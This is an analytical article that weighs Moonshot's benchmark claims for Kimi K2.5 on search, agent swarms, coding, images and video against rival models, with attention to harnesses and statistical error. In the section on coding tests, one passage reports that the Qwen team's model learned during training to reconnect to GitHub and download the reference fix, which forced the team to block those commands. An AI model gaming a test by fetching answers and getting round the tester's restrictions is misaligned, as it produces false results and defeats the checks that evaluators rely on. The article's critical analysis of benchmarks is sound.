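Text copies of Moonshot's table, such as the one on NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2.5, are missing an entry in the row with the 57.8% and 59.2% scores, so it is unclear which models those scores belong to. The technical report lists Opus 4.5 before GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's model card for Kimi K2.5 reverses them, yet the row runs 57.8, 59.2 in both. That is consistent only if 59.2% is Gemini 3 Pro's score. The 57.8% is almost certainly Opus 4.5's, because otherwise GPT-5.2 would have scored 8 points lower with context management than OpenAI reported for it.

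With the set-ups matched, K2.5 still leads Opus 4.5 by 23.6 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 22.8 without context management. With context management, its leads are 17.1 and 15.7 points. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The scores with context management may not be fully comparable, though. The model card names only K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as using discard-all, and neither rival's score has an asterisk, so Moonshot apparently took the rivals' scores from public sources that may have used other rules.

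#### Opus 4.5's third score

After K2.5's launch, Anthropic reported a higher BrowseComp score for Opus 4.5, 67.8%, which reduces K2.5's lead over that model from 17.1 points to 7.1. Anthropic published this score alongside an 84.0% score for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6.

The three scores for Opus 4.5 span 30.8 points even though the model is the same, so the difference must come almost entirely from the harness and settings. A token allowance like the 3 million that Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam would explain much of the rise from 37.0%, since it is almost twelve times what fits in K2.5's context window.

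The same question applies to Moonshot's headline claim. K2.5's three BrowseComp scores span 17.8 points, and more work on the harness or a higher step limit might have raised them further. Developers still had not agreed on a common set-up at the end of 2026. *Jais 3* used discard-all on BrowseComp with a reset at 95,000 tokens, and cautioned that its scores for different models were not strictly comparable because the harnesses differed.

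#### GPT-5.2 Thinking

OpenAI published one BrowseComp score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 65.8%, and didn't say whether it used context management. Moonshot listed it among the scores without context management. If that is right, the fair comparison is with K2.5's 60.6%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking leads by 5.2 points, or 66 questions. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If OpenAI did use context management, the fair comparison is with K2.5's 74.9%, and K2.5 leads by 9.1 points.

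Both readings are plausible. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a feature that compresses long conversations so that GPT-5.2 Thinking can work beyond its context window, and recommended it for long tasks with many tool calls. BrowseComp tasks are of this kind, but OpenAI does not link the feature to the model's BrowseComp score.

If GPT-5.2 Thinking ran without context management, it would probably have scored higher with it. The four models above gained about 10 to 16 points, and a similar gain would put GPT-5.2 Thinking between about 76% and 82%, above K2.5's 74.9%. This is only a guess, because a model that rarely fills its context window has less to gain. Still, the possibility makes the 9.1-point lead in Moonshot's text weak evidence that K2.5 is the better searcher.

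### Does GPT-5.2 Pro count?

OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which corresponds to 986 correct answers, 38 more than K2.5 with discard-all. The 3.0-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in 13, so Pro was probably better, but the gap could be due to chance. Moonshot's claim in its announcement was about scores, however, and K2.5's 74.9% was not the highest published score.

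Moonshot could defend leaving out GPT-5.2 Pro. Pro costs $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, twelve times as much as GPT-5.2 Thinking, so someone choosing a model for everyday searches would more naturally compare K2.5 with Thinking. Benchmark tables also commonly compare each company's standard model, which prevents a developer from winning just by spending more on each question.

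That last argument is difficult to apply to BrowseComp, because K2.5's headline score also depends on letting the model use more compute on each question. Discard-all lets the model take more steps and so answer more questions correctly, and Agent Swarm extends this approach. Moonshot also knew about Pro's score, since it printed the 77.9% in its table of Agent Swarm results. A claim of "Global SOTA" would normally cover expensive models too.

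Pro should therefore be included when judging the claim Moonshot made. Moonshot could have accurately claimed the best published result for an open-weight model, as K2.5 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7.3 points under the same rule. Excluding Pro would make sense for a claim about value for money, but that would require the cost of each run, which Moonshot's technical report does not give for BrowseComp.

Agent Swarm's 78.4% is only slightly higher than Pro's score. It corresponds to 992 or 993 correct answers, six or seven more than Pro's, a lead of about 0.3 standard errors. Another run of either system could easily reverse the order.

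### How Agent Swarm reached 78.4%

In Agent Swarm, one copy of K2.5 acts as the orchestrator. It has two tools that an ordinary agent lacks, one to create a sub-agent with a name and instructions, and one to give a sub-agent a task. Several sub-agents can work at once, each with its own context window, and each returns a single message when it finishes. For the novelist question, the orchestrator might send one sub-agent to look for pharmacists who became writers, a second to look for towns with new bridges, and a third to search interviews for the schoolteacher. It would then compare their findings.

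This division of work also keeps most of the material out of the orchestrator's context window from the start, so the window fills slowly. A sub-agent may read dozens of pages, but it returns only its conclusion to the orchestrator. Discard-all, by contrast, deletes almost everything once the window is nearly full. Agent Swarm also prevents one sub-agent's bad plan from spreading to the others.

#### Training the orchestrator

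Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning while keeping the parameters of the sub-agents fixed. The sub-agents were copies of the model from an earlier point in training. The Kimi Team chose this because a swarm can get the right answer despite one sub-agent's poor work, or fail even though most of them did well, so the result of a whole task doesn't reliably show which agents deserve the credit. With the sub-agents fixed, training could concentrate on how the orchestrator divides and assigns the work.

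Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator mainly for the final result, with two temporary bonuses. The first was for creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. That bonus alone would have encouraged it to launch sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second rewarded it when sub-agents completed their tasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero.

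#### Critical steps

The Kimi Team measured the swarm's work in critical steps, which count only the longest branch when several sub-agents run at once. The idea is the same as in planning a building project, where the finishing date depends on the slowest chain of jobs. If a search has *T* stages, the number of critical steps is

critical steps = Σ ( *S*<sub>main</sub> + max *S*<sub>sub</sub> ), summed over the *T* stages

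where *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max *S*<sub>sub</sub> is the number taken by the busiest sub-agent in that stage.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 20, 35 and 60 steps. It then uses another step to launch two more, which take 10 and 40, and a final step to answer. The number of critical steps is (1 + 60) + (1 + 40) + 1 = 103. The total number of steps is 168, with 3 from the orchestrator, 115 from the first three sub-agents and 50 from the other two.

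Now suppose it launches seven more sub-agents in the first stage, each taking 60 steps. The critical steps stay at 103 because the longest branch is unchanged, but total steps rise by 420 to 588. Critical steps are therefore a reasonable measure of how long the user waits but a poor measure of how much computing is used. The Kimi Team report that Agent Swarm beat discard-all on BrowseComp with far fewer critical steps, so its answers could arrive sooner, but this doesn't show that they took less computing. Moonshot doesn't give total steps for either method.

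On BrowseComp, Moonshot limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each sub-agent to 100. Even if every assignment took one orchestrator step, the orchestrator could create a sub-agent in the first step and then assign 14 tasks of 100 steps each, for 1,400 sub-agent steps on one question. The total could be higher if it can launch several sub-agents in a single step.

#### The gain from the swarm

The Kimi Team report that the swarm improved the BrowseComp score by 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 78.4%. The baseline is a single agent whose search fails whenever its context window fills up. Compared with a single agent that uses discard-all, the swarm gains 3.5 points, or 44 to 45 questions, which is about two standard errors. Most of the improvement over 60.6% therefore does not require a swarm.

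*Kimi K2.5*, a review published on Hugging Face two weeks after the launch, cites a reported score of 78.6% for Alibaba's later Qwen3.5, using discard-all and no swarm. A score near 78% therefore did not require several agents, though this does not show what K2.5 could have scored without a swarm.

### WideSearch and Moonshot's own swarm test

A swarm should help most when a task has many independent parts. WideSearch asks for large amounts of information from many sources, whereas BrowseComp asks for a single hidden fact. Its score is an F1 score, which combines two shares, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a model returns that are correct, and recall is the share of the required items that it finds:

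F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task requires 100 items and a model returns 90, of which 72 are correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 72%, and its F1 score is about 76%. A model cannot do well by returning only a few items it is sure of or by returning everything it finds.

As a single agent, K2.5 scored 72.7% on WideSearch, 3.5 points below Opus 4.5's 76.2%. Agent Swarm, which runs several copies of K2.5, raised its score to 79.0%, 2.8 points above Opus 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi Team calls this a new state of the art, but Opus 4.5 was run only as a single agent. Moonshot measured the Opus 4.5 score itself and did not test GPT-5.2 on WideSearch.

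The improvement in speed on WideSearch is clearer. Agent Swarm reached a given F1 score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. Between targets of 30% and 70%, the single agent's time increased from 1.8 to 7.0 times a fixed baseline, while the swarm's increased from 0.6 to 1.6 times. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, uses the upper figure, citing time savings of "up to 4.5x".

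Among tests with a matching single-agent score, Agent Swarm produced its biggest gain on Moonshot's in-house test. The test covers searching the open web, downloading many files, reading more than 100 documents at once, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Working alone, K2.5 scored 41.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%. With Agent Swarm, K2.5 scored 58.3%. Moonshot designed the tasks to reward splitting up the work, so a large gain is unsurprising. The company also has an incentive to build a test that suits its product, and outsiders cannot check the results without the tasks. The test is better evidence that the swarm works as intended than that K2.5 beats Opus 4.5.

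### Three narrower search tests

The table gives the scores for the other public search tests, with WideSearch for comparison. All of K2.5's scores are for a single agent, and an asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 32.5* | 76.2* | – | 57.0 |
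| DeepSearchQA | 77.1 | 60.9* | 76.1* | 71.3* | 63.2* |
| FinSearchComp (T2 and T3) | 67.8 | 59.1* | 66.2* | – | 49.9 |
| Seal-0 | 57.4 | 49.5* | 47.7* | 45.0 | 45.5* |

K2.5 has the highest score on DeepSearchQA, FinSearchComp and Seal-0. DeepSearchQA, from Google DeepMind, tests how completely a research agent answers a question. FinSearchComp covers financial research, and Moonshot reports two of its parts, T2 and T3. Seal-0 is the main part of SealQA, which tests reasoning with search results.

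K2.5 and Opus 4.5 were effectively level on the first two tests, where K2.5 led by only 1.0 and 1.6 points, each from a single run. If each question were scored as right or wrong, DeepSearchQA would need about 14,000 questions for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors. K2.5's lead on Seal-0 is more convincing because Moonshot averaged four runs and K2.5 finished 7.9 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came second, and 9.7 ahead of Opus 4.5.

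Moonshot reran these three tests itself for nine of the eleven rival scores, all except Gemini 3 Pro's on FinSearchComp and GPT-5.2 Thinking's on Seal-0. The instructions Moonshot published for all its search tests begin by identifying the model as Kimi, and the company does not say whether it changed that line for rivals.

The handling of long searches probably also favoured K2.5 over DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot used no context management on any of the four tests in the table and counted a search that overflowed the context window as a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2's window is half the size of K2.5's, so it would have overflowed sooner. This may explain part of its low 32.5% on WideSearch, where a model has to collect a lot of material. A small window is a disadvantage for users too, but a simple context reset can make up for some of it, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's BrowseComp score by 16.2 points.

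## How close was Kimi K2.5 on coding?

K2.5 was a few points behind the best closed models on coding. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test in Moonshot's announcement, it scored 76.8%, behind Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking and just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. When outside testers ran the models in a shared harness, K2.5 scored about four to seven points lower than Moonshot had reported, which put it behind Gemini. K2.5 did not beat all three rivals on any of the nine coding tests in Moonshot's main table. It had the highest published SWE-bench Verified score among the open models compared here, but it did not lead them in every shared harness.

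### One task from issue to verdict

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub that the project's developers later resolved. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django and 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, together 61% of the test.

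OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, which checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break.

The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django from before the fix. It has to find the right file, where two classes use the same pattern, and change the pattern's ending to `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. The harness applies the model's edits as a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there shows that the patch broke something else.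 The model fails the task if any test in either group fails.

Most of the tasks are short. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 455 of the 500 as taking under an hour and only three as taking more than four hours.

### Twenty tasks out of 500

K2.5's score corresponds to 384 solved tasks, about 20 fewer than Opus 4.5, 16 fewer than GPT-5.2, and three more than Gemini 3 Pro. By the simple formula, the standard error is just under two percentage points for each score and about 2.6 for each gap. Opus's lead over K2.5 is 1.6 standard errors, GPT-5.2's is 1.2, and K2.5's lead over Gemini is 0.2.

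Moonshot averaged five runs, which reduces only part of this error. If a model makes *k* runs on *n* tasks, then

standard error = √( (*V* + *R*/*k*) / *n* )

where *V* measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and *R* measures how much the result on a given task varies from run to run. Suppose K2.5 always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 16.4%, and solves the other 13.6% half the time. Its average score is 76.8%, *V* is 0.144 and *R* is 0.034. One run has a standard error of 1.9 points and five runs have one of 1.7. A thousand runs would still leave it at 1.7, which is the error from the choice of tasks.

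The fact that all the models attempt the same tasks helps more. The standard error of a gap *g* then depends on *d*, the share of tasks that exactly one of the two models solves:

standard error of the gap = √( (*d* − *g*²) / *n* )

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a paper on using AI models to grade agents, reports how often two models get different results on the same SWE-bench Verified task. K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, differ on 16.8% of tasks. If K2.5 and Opus 4.5 differ about as often, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so Opus's 4.1-point lead is a little over two standard errors. Opus was therefore probably better than K2.5 on tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2's lead over K2.5 is less certain, and Gemini and K2.5 were level.

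### Four makers, four harnesses

The set-ups also differed. Moonshot's harness had six tools, including a command line, and the company wrote instructions tailored to the tests. Its technical report includes the instructions for web search and computer use, but not the ones for these tests.

*Kimi K2.5* reports that the model did best in non-thinking mode on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot does not publish the thinking-mode scores or explain the difference. One possible reason is that a coding agent can run its code and see what fails, which makes long reasoning beforehand less useful. Choosing the better of two modes after seeing the results also tends to raise a score slightly.

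The companies behind the rival models disclose less about some parts of their set-ups. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in a research environment that may differ slightly from its product, but its announcement doesn't describe the tools or instructions. Google DeepMind's results table labels Gemini 3 Pro's score as a single attempt. Anthropic's instructions for this test have resembled the short, general ones on the official leaderboard, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that also runs the test.

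Labs sometimes use different numbers of tasks because some tasks do not run reliably on every computer system. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later releases. OpenAI does not give the number for GPT-5.2. The effect is probably small. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and estimates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard by 0.1 points.

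### The models in a shared harness

Several outside testers have run K2.5 and its rivals in the same harness. The official SWE-bench leaderboard and Vals AI both use mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a competing open-weight model from Alibaba, reports results from both that harness and a fuller one, SWE-agent. The table also includes two other open-weight models released before K2.5, GLM-4.7 from Z.ai and MiniMax-M2.1 from MiniMax. GLM-4.7's published score comes from *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its next model. All scores are percentages.

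| Who ran the test | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores, set-ups differ | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 73.8 | – |
| Official leaderboard, February 2026 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | – | 70.8 | – | – |
| Vals AI | 70.0 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen team, SWE-agent | 73.2 | 78.2 | – | – | 70.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
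| Qwen team, mini-SWE-agent | 70.8 | 77.8 | – | – | 67.2 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

Opus 4.5 beat K2.5 by 5.0 to 7.0 points in all four shared set-ups, so Moonshot's 4.1-point gap slightly understated Opus's lead. Because the testers agree, it is unlikely that one odd harness produced that lead. But they all used the same 500 tasks, so their agreement does not remove the error from the choice of tasks.

The comparison with Gemini changed more. The Kimi Team write that K2.5 outperformed Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, but in the Vals AI run Gemini finished 6.4 points (32 tasks) ahead. Gemini's score in that run was almost the same as the one Google reported, while K2.5's was 6.8 points below the one Moonshot reported. GPT-5.2 also stayed ahead of K2.5, by 5.8 points in the Vals AI run and by 1.4 on the official leaderboard, where GPT-5.2 ran one reasoning level below xhigh.

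Most of the gap between K2.5 and Opus came from tasks of medium length. K2.5 solved 66% of the tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour and Opus solved 75%, a difference that accounts for about 23 of the 32 tasks that separate the two models. On tasks that take under 15 minutes, K2.5 solved 85% and Opus 88%.

Thinking mode may explain part of K2.5's drop. Moonshot found that K2.5 did worse in that mode, and the official leaderboard and Vals AI may both have used it, since the leaderboard lists K2.5 with high reasoning and Vals AI used each provider's default settings. The simpler harness probably contributed too, since K2.5 scored 2.4 points higher in the Qwen team's tests when it had SWE-agent's extra tools. Scores can also differ between runs on the same harness. MiniMax-M2.1 scored 74.8% in one mini-SWE-agent run and 70.4% in another.

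### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

On 23 February 2026, four weeks after K2.5's launch, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI had created the test in 2024 from an older version. It had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks, then kept 500. OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning the test.

The first was that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the issue describes one bug in a SymPy function, but the tests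 also check the fixes for two others.

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the test, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models in January 2026 would have been close to that limit. K2.5 would trail Opus by 4.9 points on the remaining 418 tasks, compared with 4.1 points on the full test.

OpenAI's second reason is that the models had probably seen the issues and fixes in training, since the projects are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the Django version that had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the main change in a real fix, and Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's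 comment from the original code word for word.

By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the tasks in the Vals AI run, leaving 15 unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. Either the model was very good at inferring unstated requirements, it had memorized them, or the flaws were less serious than the engineers thought. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

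OpenAI stood to gain somewhat from the change, since GPT-5.2 was behind Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but level with it on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended. The examples it published are still strong evidence. OpenAI did not question K2.5, but Moonshot increased the share of code-related material in K2.5's training, and there is no obvious reason the model would have seen less of these projects than its rivals.

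A model can also look up the answer during the test. Its copy of the project may contain later versions of the code, including the developers' fix, and an agent with a command line can search them. The Qwen team removed that history, but during training their model learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the fix, so they had to block such commands. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access. K2.5 also had a command line, and Moonshot doesn't say whether it took either precaution.

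### Results on fresh tasks

Tasks that developers resolved only recently avoid most of these problems. On its *SWE-rebench* leaderboard, the cloud company Nebius regularly adds new GitHub issues, runs every model in the same harness, and flags tasks older than a model's release.

The January 2026 round had 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar (2026). *GLM-5* reports that GPT-5.2 at xhigh solved 51.7% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 46.7%, Opus 4.5 43.8% and K2.5 37.9%. K2.5 was last of the four, as in the Vals AI run. With five attempts at each of the 48 tasks, K2.5 solved half of them at least once, while the other three models each solved 58.3%.

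The ranking is uncertain because the test had only 48 tasks. The leaderboard lists a margin of only 1.2 points for K2.5's score, but that can only reflect variation between runs. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 7 points. K2.5 trailed Opus by the equivalent of about three tasks and GPT-5.2 by fewer than seven. In the same round, K2.5 also scored below its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking (43.8%), which it beat by 9.8 points in the Vals AI run.

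The test method may also have lowered K2.5's January score. For the February round, SWE-rebench removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped worked examples from the instructions, and supplied the names of functions that the hidden tests call. K2.5 then scored 58.5% on 57 new tasks, 20.6 points more than in January, while GPT-5.2 at medium effort rose by 13.4 points to 64.4%. The tasks also changed, so the cause of K2.5's larger gain is unclear. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have no February scores.

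These results do not suggest that K2.5 depended on remembered fixes more than Opus did. From the Vals AI run to the January round, K2.5's score fell by 32.1 points, Opus's by 32.6 and GPT-5.2's by 24.1. K2.5 trailed its rivals on the fresh tasks, as it did in the shared harnesses, but there were too few of these tasks to measure the gap.

### The other eight coding tests

The table shows all nine coding rows in Moonshot's main table, in percent. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself.

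| Test | What it asks | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix issues in Python projects | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | Harder software tasks in four languages | 50.7 | 55.4* | 55.6 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix issues in several other languages | 73.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
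| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 46.4 |
| PaperBench (CodeDev) | Write the code behind AI research papers | 63.5 | 72.9* | 63.7* | – | 47.1 |
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws from a brief description | 41.3 | 50.6 | – | 39.9* | 17.3* |
| SciCode | Solve scientific programming problems | 48.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 56.1 | 38.9 |
| OJBench (C++) | Solve programming contest problems | 57.4 | 54.6* | – | 68.5* | 54.7* |
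| LiveCodeBench (v6) | Solve recent contest problems | 85.0 | 82.2* | – | 87.4* | 83.3 |

Compared with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, K2.5 ranked second on four coding tests, but three of those have no GPT-5.2 score. It ranked last on four others. K2.5 beat Opus 4.5 only on the two contest tests, which have short, self-contained problems. Opus led by 4.1 to 9.4 points on the tests that require longer work with files and tools.

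SWE-Bench Pro is the best check on the SWE-bench Verified results because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of remembered answers on it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. K2.5 trailed Opus and GPT-5.2 by nearly five points on Pro, slightly more than on Verified. The Qwen team ran Opus and K2.5 in the same two harnesses, and Opus led on Pro by 4.3 points in one and 7.4 in the other.

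K2.5's narrow lead over GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual also depends on comparing scores from separate set-ups. The Qwen team used SWE-agent and measured K2.5 at 63.7% and Opus at 71.7%, which are 9.3 and 5.8 points below Moonshot's figures. They did not test GPT-5.2.

Moonshot ran K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the test's default harness, Terminus-2. It used non-thinking mode because K2.5's method of managing context in thinking mode does not work with the way Terminus-2 stores a conversation. The 50.8% score may therefore understate what K2.5 could do, though non-thinking mode was the better choice on the SWE-bench tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so even Opus's 8.5-point lead is little more than one standard error by the simple formula.

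K2.5's score also depended on the format of its commands. With JSON, the format Moonshot used, it scored 49.4% in the Qwen team's run, which supports Moonshot's figure. With XML, another common format, it scored 38.8%. Opus's score changed by only 1.1 points. A developer who connects K2.5 to an unfamiliar coding program may therefore get much worse results than the table suggests.

### Best among open models?

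Moonshot's claim was about open models, and published SWE-bench Verified scores support it for the competitors in the table of shared harnesses. K2.5 scored 76.8%, which is 3.0 points (about 15 tasks) above GLM-4.7 and 3.7 points (about 18 tasks) above DeepSeek-V3.2. It also beat DeepSeek on all eight coding tests for which Moonshot lists a DeepSeek score.

K2.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was larger than Moonshot's table shows. The table gives DeepSeek 46.4%, but *GLM-5* lists that score under a different harness, Claude Code. With Terminus-2, the harness Moonshot used for K2.5, DeepSeek scored 39.3%, so K2.5's lead was 11.5 points instead of 4.4.

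DeepSeek was not K2.5's strongest competitor on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.1, with less than a quarter as many parameters, beat K2.5 by 4.8 points in the Vals AI run and by 1.6 in the Qwen team's SWE-agent run. GLM-4.7 also beat K2.5 in the SWE-agent run, by 1.0 point. K2.5 came first among these four open models only in the Qwen team's mini-SWE-agent run, by 0.4 points, or two tasks. Moonshot could fairly announce the highest published score, but the runs on shared harnesses do not show that K2.5 was the best open model on this test.

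Other results better support the broader claim that K2.5 was the strongest open model for coding. In the Qwen team's runs, it beat DeepSeek, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 on SWE-Bench Pro in both harnesses. Its published scores were also well above GLM-4.7's on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (50.8% vs. 41.0%) and CyberGym (41.3% vs. 23.5%). But on SWE-bench Multilingual, MiniMax-M2.1 was ahead by 2.5 points in one shared harness and 0.2 in the other. K2.5 was probably the best all-round choice of the four, by a small margin that depended on the harness.

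Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, emphasizes front-end development, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. None of the nine tests measures how a finished page looks or responds to a user. Moonshot supports its front-end claims with demonstrations, and its in-house coding test compares K2.5 only with the earlier K2.

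## How close was Kimi K2.5 on images, video and computer use?

K2.5 was close to the best closed models on images and video. In the two image and video tests in Moonshot's announcement, it came third of four on MMMU-Pro and second on VideoMMMU, and chance could explain most of the gaps. It had the sole highest score in nine of the 21 image and video rows in Moonshot's main table. Several of those leads are doubtful because GPT-5.2 returned no answer to about a tenth of the questions, and Moonshot counted each missing answer as wrong. On computer use, K2.5 was a few points behind Opus 4.5. Moonshot's very low computer-use scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro probably reflect its test harness more than the models' abilities.

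### MMMU-Pro

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a set of about 11,500 questions with images from university exams, quizzes and textbooks. It covers 30 subjects, including accounting, music, clinical medicine and electronics. In one question, the model is given a table of prices for apples and textbooks over three years and has to find the consumer price index in 2014, with 2015 as the base year, for a basket of 200 apples and 290 textbooks. The basket cost $58,280 in 2014 and $40,820 in 2015, so the index is 100 × 58,280 / 40,820, or about 143. The model has to pick that number from ten options.

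Models could answer some of the original MMMU questions without looking at the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks the model to match the letters A to E to the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, shown in a drawing. Llama 3 70B, which reads only text, replied that it could not see the image but still answered correctly by picking the option with the stages in their standard order.

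To remove such questions, Yue and colleagues had four text-only models attempt MMMU ten times each without the images. They dropped any question that at least three of the four models got right more than half the time. They then drew 60 questions per subject from the rest, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and discarded another 70 questions, which left 1,730. Each question comes in two formats, one with separate text and images and one as a screenshot or photo of the whole question. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 64.7% with the original options, 54.0% with the longer list and 49.7% on the screenshots.

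K2.5 scored 78.5%, 2.5 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and 1.0 behind GPT-5.2. With 1,730 different questions, the gap between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Gemini's lead is 1.8 standard errors and GPT-5.2's is 0.7, so neither lead is certain. K2.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is about three standard errors.

Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score 73.0% (low), 80.8% (medium) or 85.4% (high) on MMMU-Pro. They based these estimates on experts' earlier answers to MMMU and did not test anyone on the new version, so the comparison with K2.5 is rough.

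#### An outside result

In its launch-day article, *Kimi K2.5*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that the model scored 75% on MMMU-Pro in thinking mode, 3.5 points below Moonshot's figure. If both ran the full test, they used the same questions, so the difference must come from the set-up or from variation between runs.

Artificial Analysis also placed K2.5 slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and level with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. That agrees with Moonshot's table except on Opus, which Moonshot scored 4.5 points below K2.5. As with coding, K2.5 looked a little weaker against Opus when one outside tester ran both models. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon shared the top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro* leaderboard, at 89%.

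### VideoMMMU

VideoMMMU tests whether a model can learn from a lecture. *Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 300 university-level YouTube videos on 30 subjects in six disciplines, averaging about eight and a half minutes each. Each video has three questions. A perception question asks for something the video shows or a speaker mentions, such as a number in handwritten notes. A comprehension question checks whether the model understood the explanation, and an adaptation question requires it to apply the lesson to a new problem. The multiple-choice questions have ten options.

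In one video, a lecturer calculates how long a projectile stays in the air after someone launches it at 25 degrees from a platform 15 metres high. The comprehension question changes the angle to 30 degrees. Suppose the launch speed is 20 metres per second, a figure invented for this example. The upward speed is then 10 metres per second, and the height after *t* seconds is

*y* = 15 + 10*t* − 4.9*t*²

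The projectile lands when *y* = 0, after about 3.0 seconds. A model that Hu and colleagues tested used the textbook shortcut *t* = 2*v*/*g*, where *v* is the upward speed and *g* is gravity, instead of the correct method the lecturer had shown. The shortcut works only if the projectile lands at its starting height, and here it would give 2.0 seconds.

K2.5 scored 86.6%, nine questions behind Gemini 3 Pro, and the four models' scores span only 3.2 points. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about 1.6 points by the simple formula, and somewhat more in practice because each video has three questions. K2.5 was therefore level with all three rivals. All four models scored well above the 74.4% that Hu and colleagues measured for senior undergraduates, who could use their notes but not the internet.

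A high score does not show how much a model learned from the videos, because it may already know the material. GPT-4o answered about 48% of the adaptation questions correctly before it saw the videos and about 56% afterwards. Hu and colleagues measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that a viewer achieves:

knowledge gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

By this measure, the students gained 33.1% and GPT-4o gained 15.6%. Moonshot reports only K2.5's total score. Many of the adaptation questions come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, so the two headline tests overlap.

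### How K2.5 takes in video

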